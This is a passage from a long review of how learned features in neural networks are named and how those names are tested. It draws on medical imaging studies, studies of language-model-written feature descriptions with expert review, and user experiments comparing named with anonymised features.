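L'Imperio and colleagues call the association quantity-dependent, but these figures look more like a threshold, with no sign of extra risk until the feature is widespread, though the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure. In their main planned analysis, they counted the feature as present if it was in several areas or widespread. The hazard ratio was then 1.55 for death from any cause and 1.86 for death from colorectal cancer. The colorectal cancer result was not statistically significant, but only 36 patients had died of the disease.

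This is good evidence that what the pathologists learned to see is associated with survival in new patients from another country. L'Imperio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes from one hospital and two pathologists.

#### What the high accuracies do not prove

A person could recognise the feature perfectly without knowing why it goes with shorter survival. One obvious explanation is that a tumour reaches more fat once it has grown through the bowel wall, and pathologists already record tumour depth. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis within a single depth category, T3, and found that both the risk score and the feature still predicted survival, so depth category does not fully explain the result.

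They suggest several other explanations. Fat in the bowel wall may matter in itself, perhaps because of obesity or inflammatory bowel disease. Fat cells may help the tumour, as they seem to in some other cancers. Or the feature may be a sign of an irregular tumour edge, which looks similar. Neither the recognition test nor the hazard ratios can distinguish between these explanations.

The accuracies also do not prove that the survival model responds to fat. The regression shows that risk scores are higher for patients with more of these patches, but something else in the patches, such as the small groups of abnormal cells, could be raising the scores.

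### Testing the words on their own

The raters in both studies had seen many examples, so they might have done just as well if the researchers had called the feature "Cluster 72". Their success is therefore weak evidence that the name fits. To test the name and definition, researchers have to give them to someone without showing any examples.

Suppose a doctor reads the name "bright horizontal line" and picks the clips that fit it from a set of 100 new ones, of which 50 activate Unit 37. The doctor picks 48 of the active clips but also 30 of the inactive ones. Another doctor reads "pleural line" and picks 45 active and 6 inactive clips. The second name is better because the first is too broad and fits many inactive clips. If doctors miss many of the active clips, the name is too narrow. The clips should include weak activations as well as strong ones, and the doctors should not have helped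 to choose the name.

A reader who doesn't know what a pleural line looks like will fail the test even if the name is accurate. The test also can't separate two things that always occur together, so a unit that responds to the muscle just above the line might pass as "pleural line".

Research on the tumour-adipose feature includes something close to this test. Another group of pathologists had defined a similar pattern by eye and called it SARIFA (stroma areactive invasion front areas). According to *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, a case is positive if at least one tumour gland or more than five tumour cells touch fat cells directly, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between. The group examined 175 patches from Wulczyn and colleagues' cluster and 125 from outside it to see whether the patterns matched. A later meta-analysis,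 *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, describes the overlap as substantial. This supports the name because the definition did not come from the model. But the people who judged the patches had also written the definition, and readers who had only the written definition might apply it differently.

The tumour-adipose feature and SARIFA overlap substantially but are not identical. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* points out that SARIFA requires contact between tumour and fat, while the feature requires only that they be close. "Tumour touching fat" would therefore be too narrow a name for the cluster. The written definition of SARIFA also varies a little between papers. *SARIFA Is Associated with Lymph Node Metastases*, a study of stomach cancer, requires five or more cells instead of more than five. Its two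 pathologists agreed with a kappa of 0.70.

A name that works in one organ also needs retesting in another. In *SARIFA and Lipid Metabolic Reprogramming in Prostate Cancer*, Mikhaleva, Martynova and colleagues (2026) found only one study of the pattern in prostate cancer, with 301 patients. The study did not formally measure agreement between readers, and the differences in survival were not significant.

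### Recognising a pattern without being able to name it

People can often see that some images belong together before they can say why. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, tested the two abilities separately. Their image classifier learns its own concepts, without labels for them. They asked 72 people 18 questions each, half about concepts from this classifier and half about concepts from an earlier one, BotCL. There were three tasks:

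- In the intruder task, the participant saw five images and picked the one that did not belong to the concept.
- In the matching task, the participant saw four images of a concept and chose another that belonged with them.
- In the naming task, the participant described a set of images in one or two words, or wrote "no pattern".

Participants did better with the new classifier's concepts in all three tasks. Accuracy was up to 25% higher for finding the intruder and up to 64% higher for matching. For naming, De Santis and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar the participants' words were, and the similarity was up to 0.35 higher. These results show that the new classifier's concepts are easier to understand than the other's, but not that any particular name is correct, because people can agree on a wrong word.

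In one of the sample questions, people can pick the intruder without knowing the right name for the concept. The intruder is the only bird among the five images, but it is also the only animal with a black coat. Someone who thinks the concept is "mammals" and someone who thinks it is "light-coloured animals" will both pick the right image. A better question would include a light-coloured bird or a black mammal. The images were also among those that activated each concept most strongly, so the test leaves out weak activations.

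People disagree a fair amount even on a much simpler task than naming. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke down the image representations of 162 vision models into 8,100 dimensions, which are learned features that group similar images. Crowd workers looked at the 64 strongest images for each of 1,059 representative dimensions and only had to say whether the images shared a meaning (such as "animals"), a visual appearance (such as a colour), both or neither.

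The median rater agreed with the majority label 67% of the time, and the median agreement between two halves of the raters was 0.57. Mahner and colleagues call the ratings reliable. If the four labels were used equally often, chance agreement would be 0.25, so the raters clearly saw something in common. But the median rater still differed from the majority about a third of the time with only four labels to choose from, so one person's free description of a feature is weak evidence of what it represents.

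The result also depended strongly on how often a dimension recurred in other models. Raters labelled as "neither" 78% of the dimensions that hardly recurred, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. The unreadable dimensions contributed about as much to a model's overall similarity structure as the others, so a team that keeps only the features people can name may discard a good part of what the model has learned.

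### Changing the named thing in the input

All the tests so far compare a name with images as they are. To find out whether the model responds to the named thing itself, researchers have to change it and leave everything else alone. For Unit 37, they could erase the pleural line from a clip, run the model again and compare both the unit's activity and the output. There are four possible results:

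| Unit 37 | Output | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The name fits, and the line matters to the prediction |
| Changes | Stays the same | The name fits, but the unit has little influence on this prediction |
| Stays the same | Changes | The line matters, but through other features, so the name belongs elsewhere |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The name is wrong, or the edit did not really remove the line |

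Even when editing the line changes both Unit 37 and the output, other features that respond to the line may have caused the change in output. To test this, researchers can repeat the edit while holding Unit 37 at its original value. If the output stays the same, the effect went through Unit 37.

The researchers also need a control edit, because erasing the line leaves a smooth strip in a grainy image and the model may react to the strip. They should erase an equally large area elsewhere and check that the unit's activity hardly changes. Adding a line to a clip that lacks one is a useful reverse test.

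The equivalent test for the tumour-adipose feature would be to replace the fat in a patch with another tissue, keep the tumour cells and see whether the risk score falls. Neither study of the feature did this, so it is still unknown whether the model responds to the fat. Tissue is hard to edit realistically, though image generators such as the one Lang and colleagues used for eye photographs and X-rays could help.

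Changing a feature directly is easier than changing the image, but it doesn't test whether the feature's name fits. De Santis and colleagues switched their concepts on and off at random and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell clearly on five of their seven datasets and hardly at all on the other two, which contained handwritten digits and skin lesions. The test shows how much the classifier depends on its concepts, but the result would be the same whatever the concepts were called.

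### How names fail

The checks catch different mistakes:

| Failure | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | "Fat" for a feature that needs tumour cells next to the fat | Readers of the name expect activity in many images where there is none |
| Too narrow | "Tumour touching fat" for a feature that is also active when they are only close | Readers of the name miss many images where the feature is active |
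| Two patterns under one name | "Pleural line" for a unit that also responds to ribs | Active images fall into two groups, and readers find one group but miss the other |
| Correlated artefact | "Cat" for a feature that responds to dark backgrounds | The name predicts activity well, but removing the cat changes nothing |
| Plausible story for noise | "Early scarring" for a feature with no consistent pattern | Experts give confident but different names, and readers do no better than chance on new images |

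Names that are too broad or too narrow are the easiest to repair, because the wrongly sorted images show what to add or remove. Ready-made labels are often too broad or too narrow. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) compared learned concepts with an existing set of labelled object parts. One concept responded to ships' masts, which had no label in the set, and another to the blaze on a dog's face, which is finer than any labelled part.

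Artefacts are more dangerous because the name can pass every test that uses ordinary images. One of the concepts in De Santis and colleagues' classifier groups animals and objects with similar dark backgrounds, and the classifier used it to recognise a cat. A participant who looked at a few such images could easily have named the concept after the animals. Experts sometimes notice artefacts in unedited images. In the colon-cancer study, the pathologists described Cluster 122 as out-of-focus regions with mostly low-grade tumour. The cluster was associated with lower risk scores, although the association was significant in only one of the two validation sets. The patches alone don't show whether the blur or the low-grade tumour accounts for the association. Blurring and sharpening the same patches would be a simple way to find out.

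To identify features that may be noise, it helps to measure their consistency before asking anyone to name them. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use a separate vision network to score how similar the image regions that activate a concept are, giving strong activations more weight. They then subtract the score for random regions. A result near zero suggests that there is nothing to name, although the separate network could miss a pattern that only a specialist would see.

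A team can also test how often the experts see patterns that aren't there by mixing in panels of randomly chosen images. If the experts name 6 of 20 random panels, the team should expect some of the other names to be meaningless too, and should keep only the names that predict the feature's activity in new images.

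## Using language models to draft names for experts

At five minutes per feature, naming the 10,000 features of a sparse autoencoder would take one expert about 830 hours:

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 5 \text{ minutes}}{60} \approx 833 \text{ hours}$$

Describing every feature once would take about 21 working weeks, and three independent descriptions of each would take 2,500 hours. Many autoencoders have even more features. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a typical range of 16,384 to 262,144 for language models in *DECODE*. Researchers therefore usually have a language model write the descriptions, which leaves open what domain experts still need to do.

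### How a program writes and scores a description

For a feature in a text model, the usual procedure is:

1. Collect passages that activate the feature, and record which words activate it and how strongly.
2. Ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common.
3. Give a language model only this description and some new passages, and ask it to predict which ones activate the feature.
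4. Score the description by how accurate the predictions are.

Steps 3 and 4 use a language model instead of a human reader to test the wording of a name without examples. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) also runs the test in the other direction, by having a language model write new passages from the description and measuring whether they activate the feature. This test mainly catches descriptions that are too broad, while step 4 mainly catches those that are too narrow, so a team should run both.

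The choice of examples matters as much for language models as for human experts. Kim and colleagues took five passages from each quarter of the activation range. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 only the products that most strongly activated each of 50 features in a fashion recommender. Features 0 to 21 mostly received broad labels such as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", which barely distinguish one product from another in a fashion shop. Feature 3 got the clearer label "women's apparel" but had one of the lowest scores for how similarly the model represented its products. Women's products made up about half of all recommendations, so even a feature with no pattern could have had mostly women's clothes among its top products.

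A high score can also hide an error that both language models make. Suppose Unit 37 responds to A-lines, but the model that writes the description labels them "pleural line." If the scoring model also applies that term to A-lines, it will predict the unit's activity well. A doctor who reads the name will look for the real pleural line and wrongly predict the unit's activity on many clips.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* describes an automatic procedure of this kind for medical scans. One model wrote descriptions for 100 features from each image model, and a separate language model ranked the true description against four others. Using a separate model helps, but both models can still lack the same medical knowledge.

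### Descriptions in a structured language

Descriptions in ordinary English are often wordy, and two descriptions of the same feature rarely match. Boggust and colleagues had a language model write them in a small formal language instead, which they developed by looking through thousands of features. Its main parts are:

| Part | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | "color" |
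| Lexeme | Any form of a word | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | Anything in a category | "red" and "blue", for the category "color" |
| Context | A pattern, but only in a certain setting | "Green Party" but not "green apple", for colours in politics |

A description can combine several parts. For a feature that responds to times such as "6 p.m.", it is `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`.

In automatic tests, these descriptions were about as accurate as descriptions in ordinary English. They were also shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two methods that use ordinary English. They were more consistent too. When the language model described the same feature from different samples of passages, its descriptions were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the other two methods. Consistent wording makes duplicate features easier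 to find.

Boggust and colleagues then tested the descriptions on 24 people, using 12 features from the language model GPT-2. Participants read a description and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation of the fourth. Participants did as well or better with the structured descriptions on 9 of the 12 features.

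This is a modest result. If the two formats were equally good and ties were impossible, the structured format would still win on nine or more features about 7% of the time, and the reported nine may include ties. Boggust and colleagues say that larger studies are needed to measure the benefit. They chose features for which both descriptions were accurate, so the study compares two ways of wording a correct description and doesn't measure how often a language model writes an accurate one.

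The participants' mistakes show that extra detail in a name can mislead readers, and that a short name can leave out context they need. One feature responds to "expected to", but its English description added that the phrase indicates anticipation. A participant therefore thought that a sentence about not knowing the meaning of "expected to" would leave the feature inactive, but it activated the feature strongly. Another feature's structured description was "days of the week", and many participants wrote only "Monday". This activated the feature weakly, because the feature responds to days within full sentences.

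All 24 participants were AI experts from the researchers' own institution, and recognising "p.m." takes no specialist training. The study therefore did not test whether a structured language would help a radiologist.

### Clinicians as readers of machine-written descriptions

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, tested whether clinicians could use a language model's descriptions of features to predict when those features would be active. They trained sparse autoencoders on the numerical representations that a search system uses to match medical questions to documents. They then gave a language model ten passages and questions that activated a feature and two documents that didn't, and it wrote a short label, a description and some keywords. Five clinicians read descriptions and judged whether the features would be active on particular passages. Their average judgement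 was right for 27 of 30 passages. In the other three, the feature was active but they had judged it inactive.

This shows that a language model can write descriptions that clinicians can understand and apply to new text. But typical descriptions are probably worse, because Bouchacourt and Brison chose the 30 features at random from the 60 with the best automatic scores, and their main autoencoder has 3,072 features. A passage counted as active only if the feature was among its 20 strongest, which left out weaker activations. The inactive passages may also have been easy to rule out if they were about different diseases.

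In the automatic tests, a language model's predictions from the written descriptions correlated at 0.440 with actual activity on new passages from the same collection. With only a list of words typical of the active passages, the correlation was 0.439, so for text, a word count may be enough for a first draft. On five other collections, the correlation for the written descriptions fell to between 0.23 and 0.33.

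One of the researchers' own examples contains a doubtful feature name. They explain a search about the effect of kidney stones on quality of life partly by a feature called "pandemic impact", though the question doesn't mention a pandemic. The name is probably too narrow, and perhaps the feature responds to the impact of health problems in general. A clinician who saw this question among the examples would likely notice the mismatch.

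The clinicians wrote no names of their own, so the study can't show whether theirs would have been better. None of the studies in this section compared domain experts' names with a language model's names for the same features. In a fair comparison, both would work from the same examples, and other experts would use each set of names to predict the features' activity in new cases.

### What happens when people review drafts

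DECODE is a program for checking machine-written descriptions. Kim and colleagues tested it with three experts in interpretability research. They call these participants domain experts, but none was recruited for knowledge of a field such as medicine. The study is still relevant because it shows how people work with drafts.

Three language models had each described all 16,384 features of an autoencoder. For each feature, DECODE shows example passages, the phrases the descriptions agree on, and the automatic scores. The participants decided whether a feature was well explained and, if not, whether the description had missed something or the feature had no clear pattern. Each participant assigned 138 to 168 labels by hand in about two hours, averaging 40 to 55 seconds per label. A classifier then extended these labels to the remaining features.

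The participants also compared pairs of similar features. One feature responded to words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", while its neighbour responded only to "state". Each description looked fine on its own, but comparing the passages side by side showed that the first feature responded to every word with that prefix except "state", so anyone who relied on its name would wrongly expect it to respond to "state" too. Participants found few such pairs, but an expert who reviews one feature at a time could easily miss them all.

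To measure the quality of the labels, Kim and colleagues built a reference set of 233 features. Using automatic scores alone, the program correctly identified only 10% of the features without a clear pattern and classed 58% of them as well explained. In the three participants' results, which include labels added by the classifier, 67–87% of these features were correctly identified, but only 55–75% of the well-explained features were, compared with 84% using automatic scores alone. A good automatic score is therefore weak evidence that a feature has a pattern worth naming.

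The classifier used to extend participants' labels to other features performed badly. On a measure averaged over the five categories, with a maximum of 1, its labels scored 0.23 to 0.29, while those that participants assigned by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65. The reference set contains many difficult cases, which probably made the classifier look worse than it is. Also, one researcher chose the final reference labels after reading a language model's reasons and may have been influenced by them.

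#### How a draft can anchor the reviewer

One participant read the phrases the language models agreed on before looking at the example passages. For one feature, the phrase was "missing". The participant searched the passages for this idea, found few matches and labelled the description as needing revision. On a closer look, the participant saw that the passages did express the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the label to "well explained". The participant reversed two more labels in this way.

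Kim and colleagues call this anchoring. The draft led the participant to look for something too literal and reject a good description, whereas the usual worry is that reviewers will accept a wrong draft. The other two participants formed their own idea from the passages first, and Kim and colleagues saw no such errors from them. The researchers recommend that programs show the evidence before the draft.

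Three reversed labels from one person are weak evidence, and Kim and colleagues didn't randomize the reading order. They also saw only the mistakes the participant later corrected, so the real number may be higher. But changing the order takes almost no effort, so their advice is still worth following.

Drafts can also be a reasonable source of ideas for someone who has already tried to describe a feature and is prepared to test the suggestion. Another participant couldn't find a pattern in one feature's passages and took a suggestion, "careful examination of records", from the descriptions. The participant then went back to the passages, found several that didn't fit and rejected the description.

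### Language models in interviews and transcripts

Language models can also automate parts of cognitive task analysis itself. In an earlier attempt to automate the handling of transcripts, *Eliciting Knowledge from Experts*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained models to find the relevant phrases in an interview and the relations between them, as a step towards flowcharts of the expert's actions. This was hard because the meaning of a remark can depend on something said much earlier, and because they had few labelled transcripts to train on. Current language models reduce both problems because they can process a whole interview at once and need few examples.

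*Automated Coding of Communications in Collaborative Problem-solving Tasks Using ChatGPT* (2024) is closely relevant to coding with a fixed set of categories, although it studied messages between team members. It found that agreement between ChatGPT and human coders varied with the task and the set of categories. Revising the instructions for one task raised kappa from 0.604 to 0.637. Among three tasks coded with the same categories, a negotiation task had the lowest agreement, both between ChatGPT and people and among people, so some of the disagreement came from the material. The models used in the study are now old, and newer ones may do better.

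A team can use a language model as a second coder if it asks the model for the exact quotation, the full cue and whether the expert saw that cue, not just a keyword. A simple program can check that every quotation occurs in the transcript, and a person can then check the codes.

There is less evidence on interviewing. Liu (2025), in *Interview AI-ssistant*, proposes a system that helps people prepare questions and adapt them during an interview. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) uses an AI system to interview participants through a link. It warns that such a system may ask shallow follow-up questions or omit details from its summaries, and it does not test whether the interviews are as good as a person's. Shallow follow-ups would be a serious weakness for naming features, because an expert's first answer is often something like "that looks wrong".

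Researchers can also interview a language model in place of an expert. *Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models* (van den Bent, Pernisch and Schlobach, 2025) describes interviews with ChatGPT and two human experts about a role-playing game, using questions based on Applied Cognitive Task Analysis. The ChatGPT interviews took less time. Structured maps of the subject that people built from the interviews captured more information than those ChatGPT generated. The journal rejected the paper, and one reviewer asked whether anyone had checked that ChatGPT's answers were correct. Interviewing a language model may be a quick way to learn a field's standard terms before meeting an expert, but it can't replace the expert's experience of particular cases.

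Johnson (2025), in *Cognitive Task Analysis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reviews 15 studies and concludes that moderate automation helps a little while full automation reduces the quality of the knowledge. This sounds plausible, but the conclusion about AI interviewers needs better support. In the study by van den Bent and colleagues, ChatGPT answered the questions. Johnson instead says that an AI system interviewed people about transportation tasks, and uses the study as a main example of the harm from full automation.

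### Dividing the work

Language models can draft descriptions for all the features, put them into a consistent format and find likely duplicates. They can probably also produce the final names for simple features, such as those that respond to one body part or type of scan, where the team can check the name against the scan's records.

Experts should spend their time on features that affect the model's output. The most useful of these to review are features that several language models describe differently, and similar features whose differences may matter in the domain. Experts should also review features with generic descriptions, such as "bright horizontal line", and influential features in which the language model finds no pattern, because a specialist may see one.

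Suppose 400 of the 10,000 features have a noticeable effect on the output. A possible plan for one expert is:

| Task | Features | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a random sample without seeing drafts | 60 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Review drafts for the other influential features | 340 | 1 | 5.7 |
| Check a random sample of the rest | 100 | 1 | 1.7 |

The total is about 12 hours instead of 830. One minute per draft is close to the pace in the DECODE study, but medical images may take longer.

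The expert should describe the sample before seeing any drafts, because the team can't otherwise find out how good the drafts are. If the expert independently writes "pleural line" and the draft has the same name, the agreement is evidence for the name, but an expert who has already read the draft may agree only because it was persuasive. The team can also see which of the expert's terms the language model never uses and add them to its instructions. Even if all 60 drafts are right, the true error rate among the influential features could still be about 5%, since at that rate a sample of 60 would contain no errors about 5% of the time.

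For the remaining features, the expert can look at the examples and note a first impression before opening the draft. The team can also deliberately attach some drafts to the wrong features, much as Smith and colleagues swapped the diagnoses on ultrasound clips. If the expert accepts many of these mismatched drafts, the reviews are too lenient and the team needs more descriptions written without a draft.

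## Testing whether users can work without feature names

Naming features takes expert time even when a language model writes the drafts, so it matters how much worse users would do if a program showed them "Feature 3" instead of "pleural line". An anonymised feature like this has a neutral label, which prevents users from applying what they know about the domain. A direct test would give two groups the same explanations, one with names from cognitive task analysis and the other with neutral labels, and compare how well they do. Nobody seems to have published such a test, but there is a comparison in formal logic, and several experiments left out the names or the domain knowledge for other reasons.

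### Anonymous symbols in logic programs

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) studied how well people understand rules that a computer learned from examples. The rules are short logic programs, and the learning system can add concepts of its own to them.

In the first line of one such program, X is related to Y by "p" if X is related to some Z by "p1" and Z is related to Y by "p1". Two more lines specify that "p1" holds between a father or mother and their child. If John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, a patient reader can work through the lines to find that "p" holds between John and Harry, but a reader who realises that "p1" means "parent" and "p" means "grandparent" knows this at once.

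Muggleton and colleagues call a symbol public for a group if everyone in it already knows what the symbol means, and private otherwise. So "pleural line" is public among doctors trained in lung ultrasound but private for most engineers. They measure a program's comprehensibility by how accurately people answer questions about it after a brief look. In their first experiment, accuracy depended on both the program's complexity and whether it contained anonymous symbols. In the second, participants could not work out a relation from examples alone, but they applied it correctly once they had the system's definition.

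The result suggests names can matter even in a task people can do by pure logic, but it may not apply to learned image features. Everyone has the concept of a parent, so the right word replaces two lines of the program with something familiar. A new word for a texture that only one model responds to would help the reader much less.

### What different tasks demand

Whether a user needs a name depends on the task, as the forward-simulation and forbidden-features tasks from *A Sim2Real Approach* illustrate. The table sorts a wider range of tasks in the same way:

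| Task | Example | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a rule | "If Unit 37 is above 0.5, answer 'sliding'" | The rule and the unit's value |
| Check an output | Does "sliding" follow from the rule? | The rule, the value and the output |
| Predict the output | Add up the contributions of all the units | The contributions |
| Change the input to reach a target | How far must Unit 37 fall before the output becomes "no sliding"? | The size of the unit's effect |
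| Find a forbidden feature | Does the model use text printed on the scan? | What each unit represents |
| Judge the model's reason | Is this a good reason to rule out a pneumothorax? | What the unit represents, and medical knowledge |

Users can do the first four tasks with symbols alone, but only if the program displays the feature's value. A doctor who has to tell from the clip whether Unit 37 is active needs to recognise the pattern, either from a name or examples. Without a name, users can change the input only on a screen, for example by moving a slider for Unit 37.

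Zytek and colleagues reviewed studies whose tasks require very different amounts of domain knowledge. One study gave 35 online workers the definition and formula of each feature and asked them to calculate its value on new data, which requires no domain knowledge. In another, interviewees said they examined a model's features to judge whether the model was plausible, which requires a lot of domain knowledge. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) lists as a key assumption behind feature-importance and counterfactual explanations that an instance's features "will make sense to the user". For symbolic tasks such as the calculation, this assumption may be stronger than necessary.

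### Recipes and medicines for aliens

Two studies from 2018 and 2019 tested how people use explanations when their knowledge of the world can't help them. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) told participants that a machine-learning system had worked out what various aliens like to eat in different situations. Participants saw the situation, a set of rules describing the alien's preferences, and a recommended meal, and had to say whether the meal fitted the rules. Each question was about a different alien, so they could not carry anything over from earlier questions. A parallel version used symptoms and invented drugs. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to look like the output of a learning system.

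They recruited 600 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, for six experiments of 100 each. After excluding those who failed the practice questions, they kept between 70 and 88 in each. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people for experiments of 150 each and kept 52 to 70 in each. They added two tasks to the original one: choosing a recommendation that fits the rules, and saying whether a change in the situation would make a recommendation right or wrong.

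Both studies varied the length of the rules, how often conditions recurred, and the number of new concepts. They also compared two ways of presenting a concept, which is the comparison most relevant to names. In one example, the rules either define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and then use the new term, or spell out "checking the news or coughing" wherever "windy" would have appeared. Narayanan and colleagues compare the defined terms to names for the nodes of a neural network.

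The table shows how many seconds each change added to a correct answer, with the range across the food and drug versions:

| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3–3.8 | 1.0–1.2 |
| One more term in the outcome of a rule | 1.3–1.7 | 1.6–2.4 |
| One more new concept | 4.6–8.4 | 5.9–6.0 |
| Concepts named, not spelled out each time | 11.8–15.3 | 7.9–13.0 |
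| One more repetition of a condition | 2.1–2.4 | 0.9–1.9 |

The effects of new concepts and of naming are statistically significant in both studies and both versions, but some of the smaller effects are not. The researchers had expected named concepts to save time, but they took longer. Accuracy did not differ significantly between named and spelled-out concepts in either study.

The cautious reading is that unfamiliar names slow users down, which probably applies to newly coined names for learned features too. The results don't show that names slow users down in general. "Windy" is an arbitrary label here, so participants had to look up its definition and ignore the word's normal meaning, whereas a doctor who reads "pleural line" doesn't need to look anything up. Each named concept also added a line to the rules. The number of concepts ranged from one to five, so the average of three extra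 lines would take 10 or 11 seconds to process, at 3.3 to 3.8 seconds each. That would be most of the effect in the first study, although Narayanan and colleagues think the effect is larger than extra lines alone would produce. In the second study, extra lines added much less time, so they explain less of the effect.

The tasks also differed in difficulty. Participants could answer "what if" questions using symbols alone, but Lage and colleagues found that these questions took about 9 to 21 seconds longer than choosing a recommendation, and participants usually got more of them wrong.

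The two studies show that people can use an explanation without relevant domain knowledge, at least if they pass the practice questions. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but kept only 367 in the analysis. Many of the others were probably rushing to get paid, but the results don't show how people who struggle with such rules would do. The studies also removed the need for domain knowledge without removing the feature names, and names like "weekend" and "coughing" are easy to read and remember. The researchers gave the invented drugs names that started with the same letter as their class (the antibiotics were Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin) to make them about as easy to use as the names of foods. Labels like "Feature 3" and "Feature 8" might be harder to work with simply because they are harder to read and remember.

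### Reaching a target with abstract labels

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, came closer to using anonymised features. They call a feature "semantic" if users can reason about it and understand what a change in its value means, as with a person's income. In their user study, however, participants saw abstract labels instead of feature names. They had to change a model's prediction using explanations that estimated how much a one-unit increase in each feature would move the prediction.

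An explanation from their work on house prices shows why users don't need names for this. For one house, the estimated effect is −0.5 for the feature LSTAT and 0.2 for the feature RM. A participant who wants to raise the prediction by 0.5 can lower LSTAT by one unit, and could do the same if it were called "Feature 11". But to know whether anyone could make that change in reality, the participant would need to know that LSTAT is the share of residents with low social status, which a homeowner can't change, and that RM is the average number of rooms.

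The study compared two models, one of which Plumb and colleagues had trained so that simple explanations would describe it more accurately. Participants found the task easier with this model and preferred using it. This is fair evidence that the accuracy of an explanation matters to users even when the features have no names. Neither model's explanations named the features, so the study can't show whether names would have made the task even easier.

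*For Better or Worse* (Kuhl et al., 2023) used a game called Alien Zoo, in which participants had to discover for themselves which features mattered. They fed plants to invented creatures and tried to increase the creatures' number, but only some of the plants affected growth. Three groups received counterfactual explanations. One group got "upward" explanations, which showed a choice that would have led to a better result, another got "downward" explanations, which showed a choice that would have led to a worse one, and the third got a mixture. A control group received no explanations.

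The number of creatures that participants produced differed significantly between most pairs of groups, so people can evidently learn to act on feedback about things they know nothing about. Afterwards, they had to say which plants were relevant and which were irrelevant. The average number of correct decisions, out of 10, was:

| Group | Correct decisions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 6.70 | 0.55 |
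| Upward | 6.62 | 0.26 |
| Mixed | 6.00 | 0.34 |
| Downward | 5.24 | 0.39 |

Guessing "relevant" or "irrelevant" for each plant would give about 5 correct answers, so the downward group did hardly better than chance. The control group had the highest average, but its standard error was large, so it may not really have been ahead. Users' performance with an anonymous feature and their ability to say whether it matters are therefore different outcomes, and an experiment on names should measure both. Players couldn't use knowledge of real plants, so the game can't show whether familiar features would have closed the gap between the two.

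### Chess concepts without words

The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero's internal representations for concepts that human players might not have. The researchers kept a concept only if another AI agent could learn it and a mathematical comparison of AlphaZero's games with human games indicated that it was new.

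Such a concept has no accepted name, and a made-up one would mean nothing to a chess player. The researchers therefore turned each concept into a set of puzzles, positions where the concept leads to the best move. Four of the world's top grandmasters solved puzzles to set a baseline, studied AlphaZero's example positions for a fixed time, and then solved more puzzles. All four improved on their baseline.

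This suggests that experts can learn to use a concept from examples without being told its name. People also learned to pick out the tumour-adipose feature from example patches, but they only had to recognise it, whereas the grandmasters had to find a move. The evidence from the grandmasters is weak because there were only four of them and no comparison group, so they could also have improved by getting used to the puzzles.

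The grandmasters were also in nearly the opposite position to the participants in the alien studies. They had no word for the concept, but they knew chess well, including what the pieces do, what a strong position looks like, and which moves players normally prefer. They may well have described the concept to themselves in chess terms. A novice given the same puzzles would probably have learned little. The study therefore supports replacing names with good examples when the users are experts, but not the broader claim that users can do without domain meaning.

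### When knowledge of the domain misleads

Feature names let users apply what they already know, which can lead them to wrong judgements as well as right ones. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compared explanations in a familiar domain, alcohol and driving, with explanations in an unfamiliar one, chemicals. In related experiments in the thesis *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI*, people's judgements were more accurate in the familiar domain, and they rated the explanations as more helpful, but only when the AI system's decisions were correct.

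This may be because people who know how alcohol affects driving can often predict a correct system's decision by working out the right answer themselves. That strategy fails when the system is faulty. If so, a group with named features could score higher at predicting a model's output without understanding the model any better. Researchers should include cases in which the model is wrong and report the results for those cases separately.

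Names can also lead people to see causes that aren't there. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022) asked people about factors related to salary, such as owning a smart watch, having an office plant and getting expensive haircuts. People who had seen an AI system's explanations gave higher estimates of what acting on these factors would achieve than people in the other groups, even for factors they thought were only weakly related to salary. A neutral label such as "Feature 3" prevents this error, but only because readers can't draw any conclusions about the world from it, including useful ones.

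### What success without names can prove

If people can complete a task with anonymised features, names are not necessary for that task, but they may still help, for example by making people faster. To find out, researchers need a group that gets the same explanations with meaningful names. The experiments with aliens, abstract labels and chess puzzles did not include one.

The comparison of named and spelled-out concepts comes closest, and its result for accuracy is easy to overstate. In one of the two versions of the task in Lage and colleagues' study, spelling out the concepts changed the log-odds of a correct answer by −0.246, with a p-value of 0.093. This implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.53 to 0.04. If people got 80% right with named concepts, the odds of a correct answer were 4 to 1, and at the lower end of the interval they would fall to

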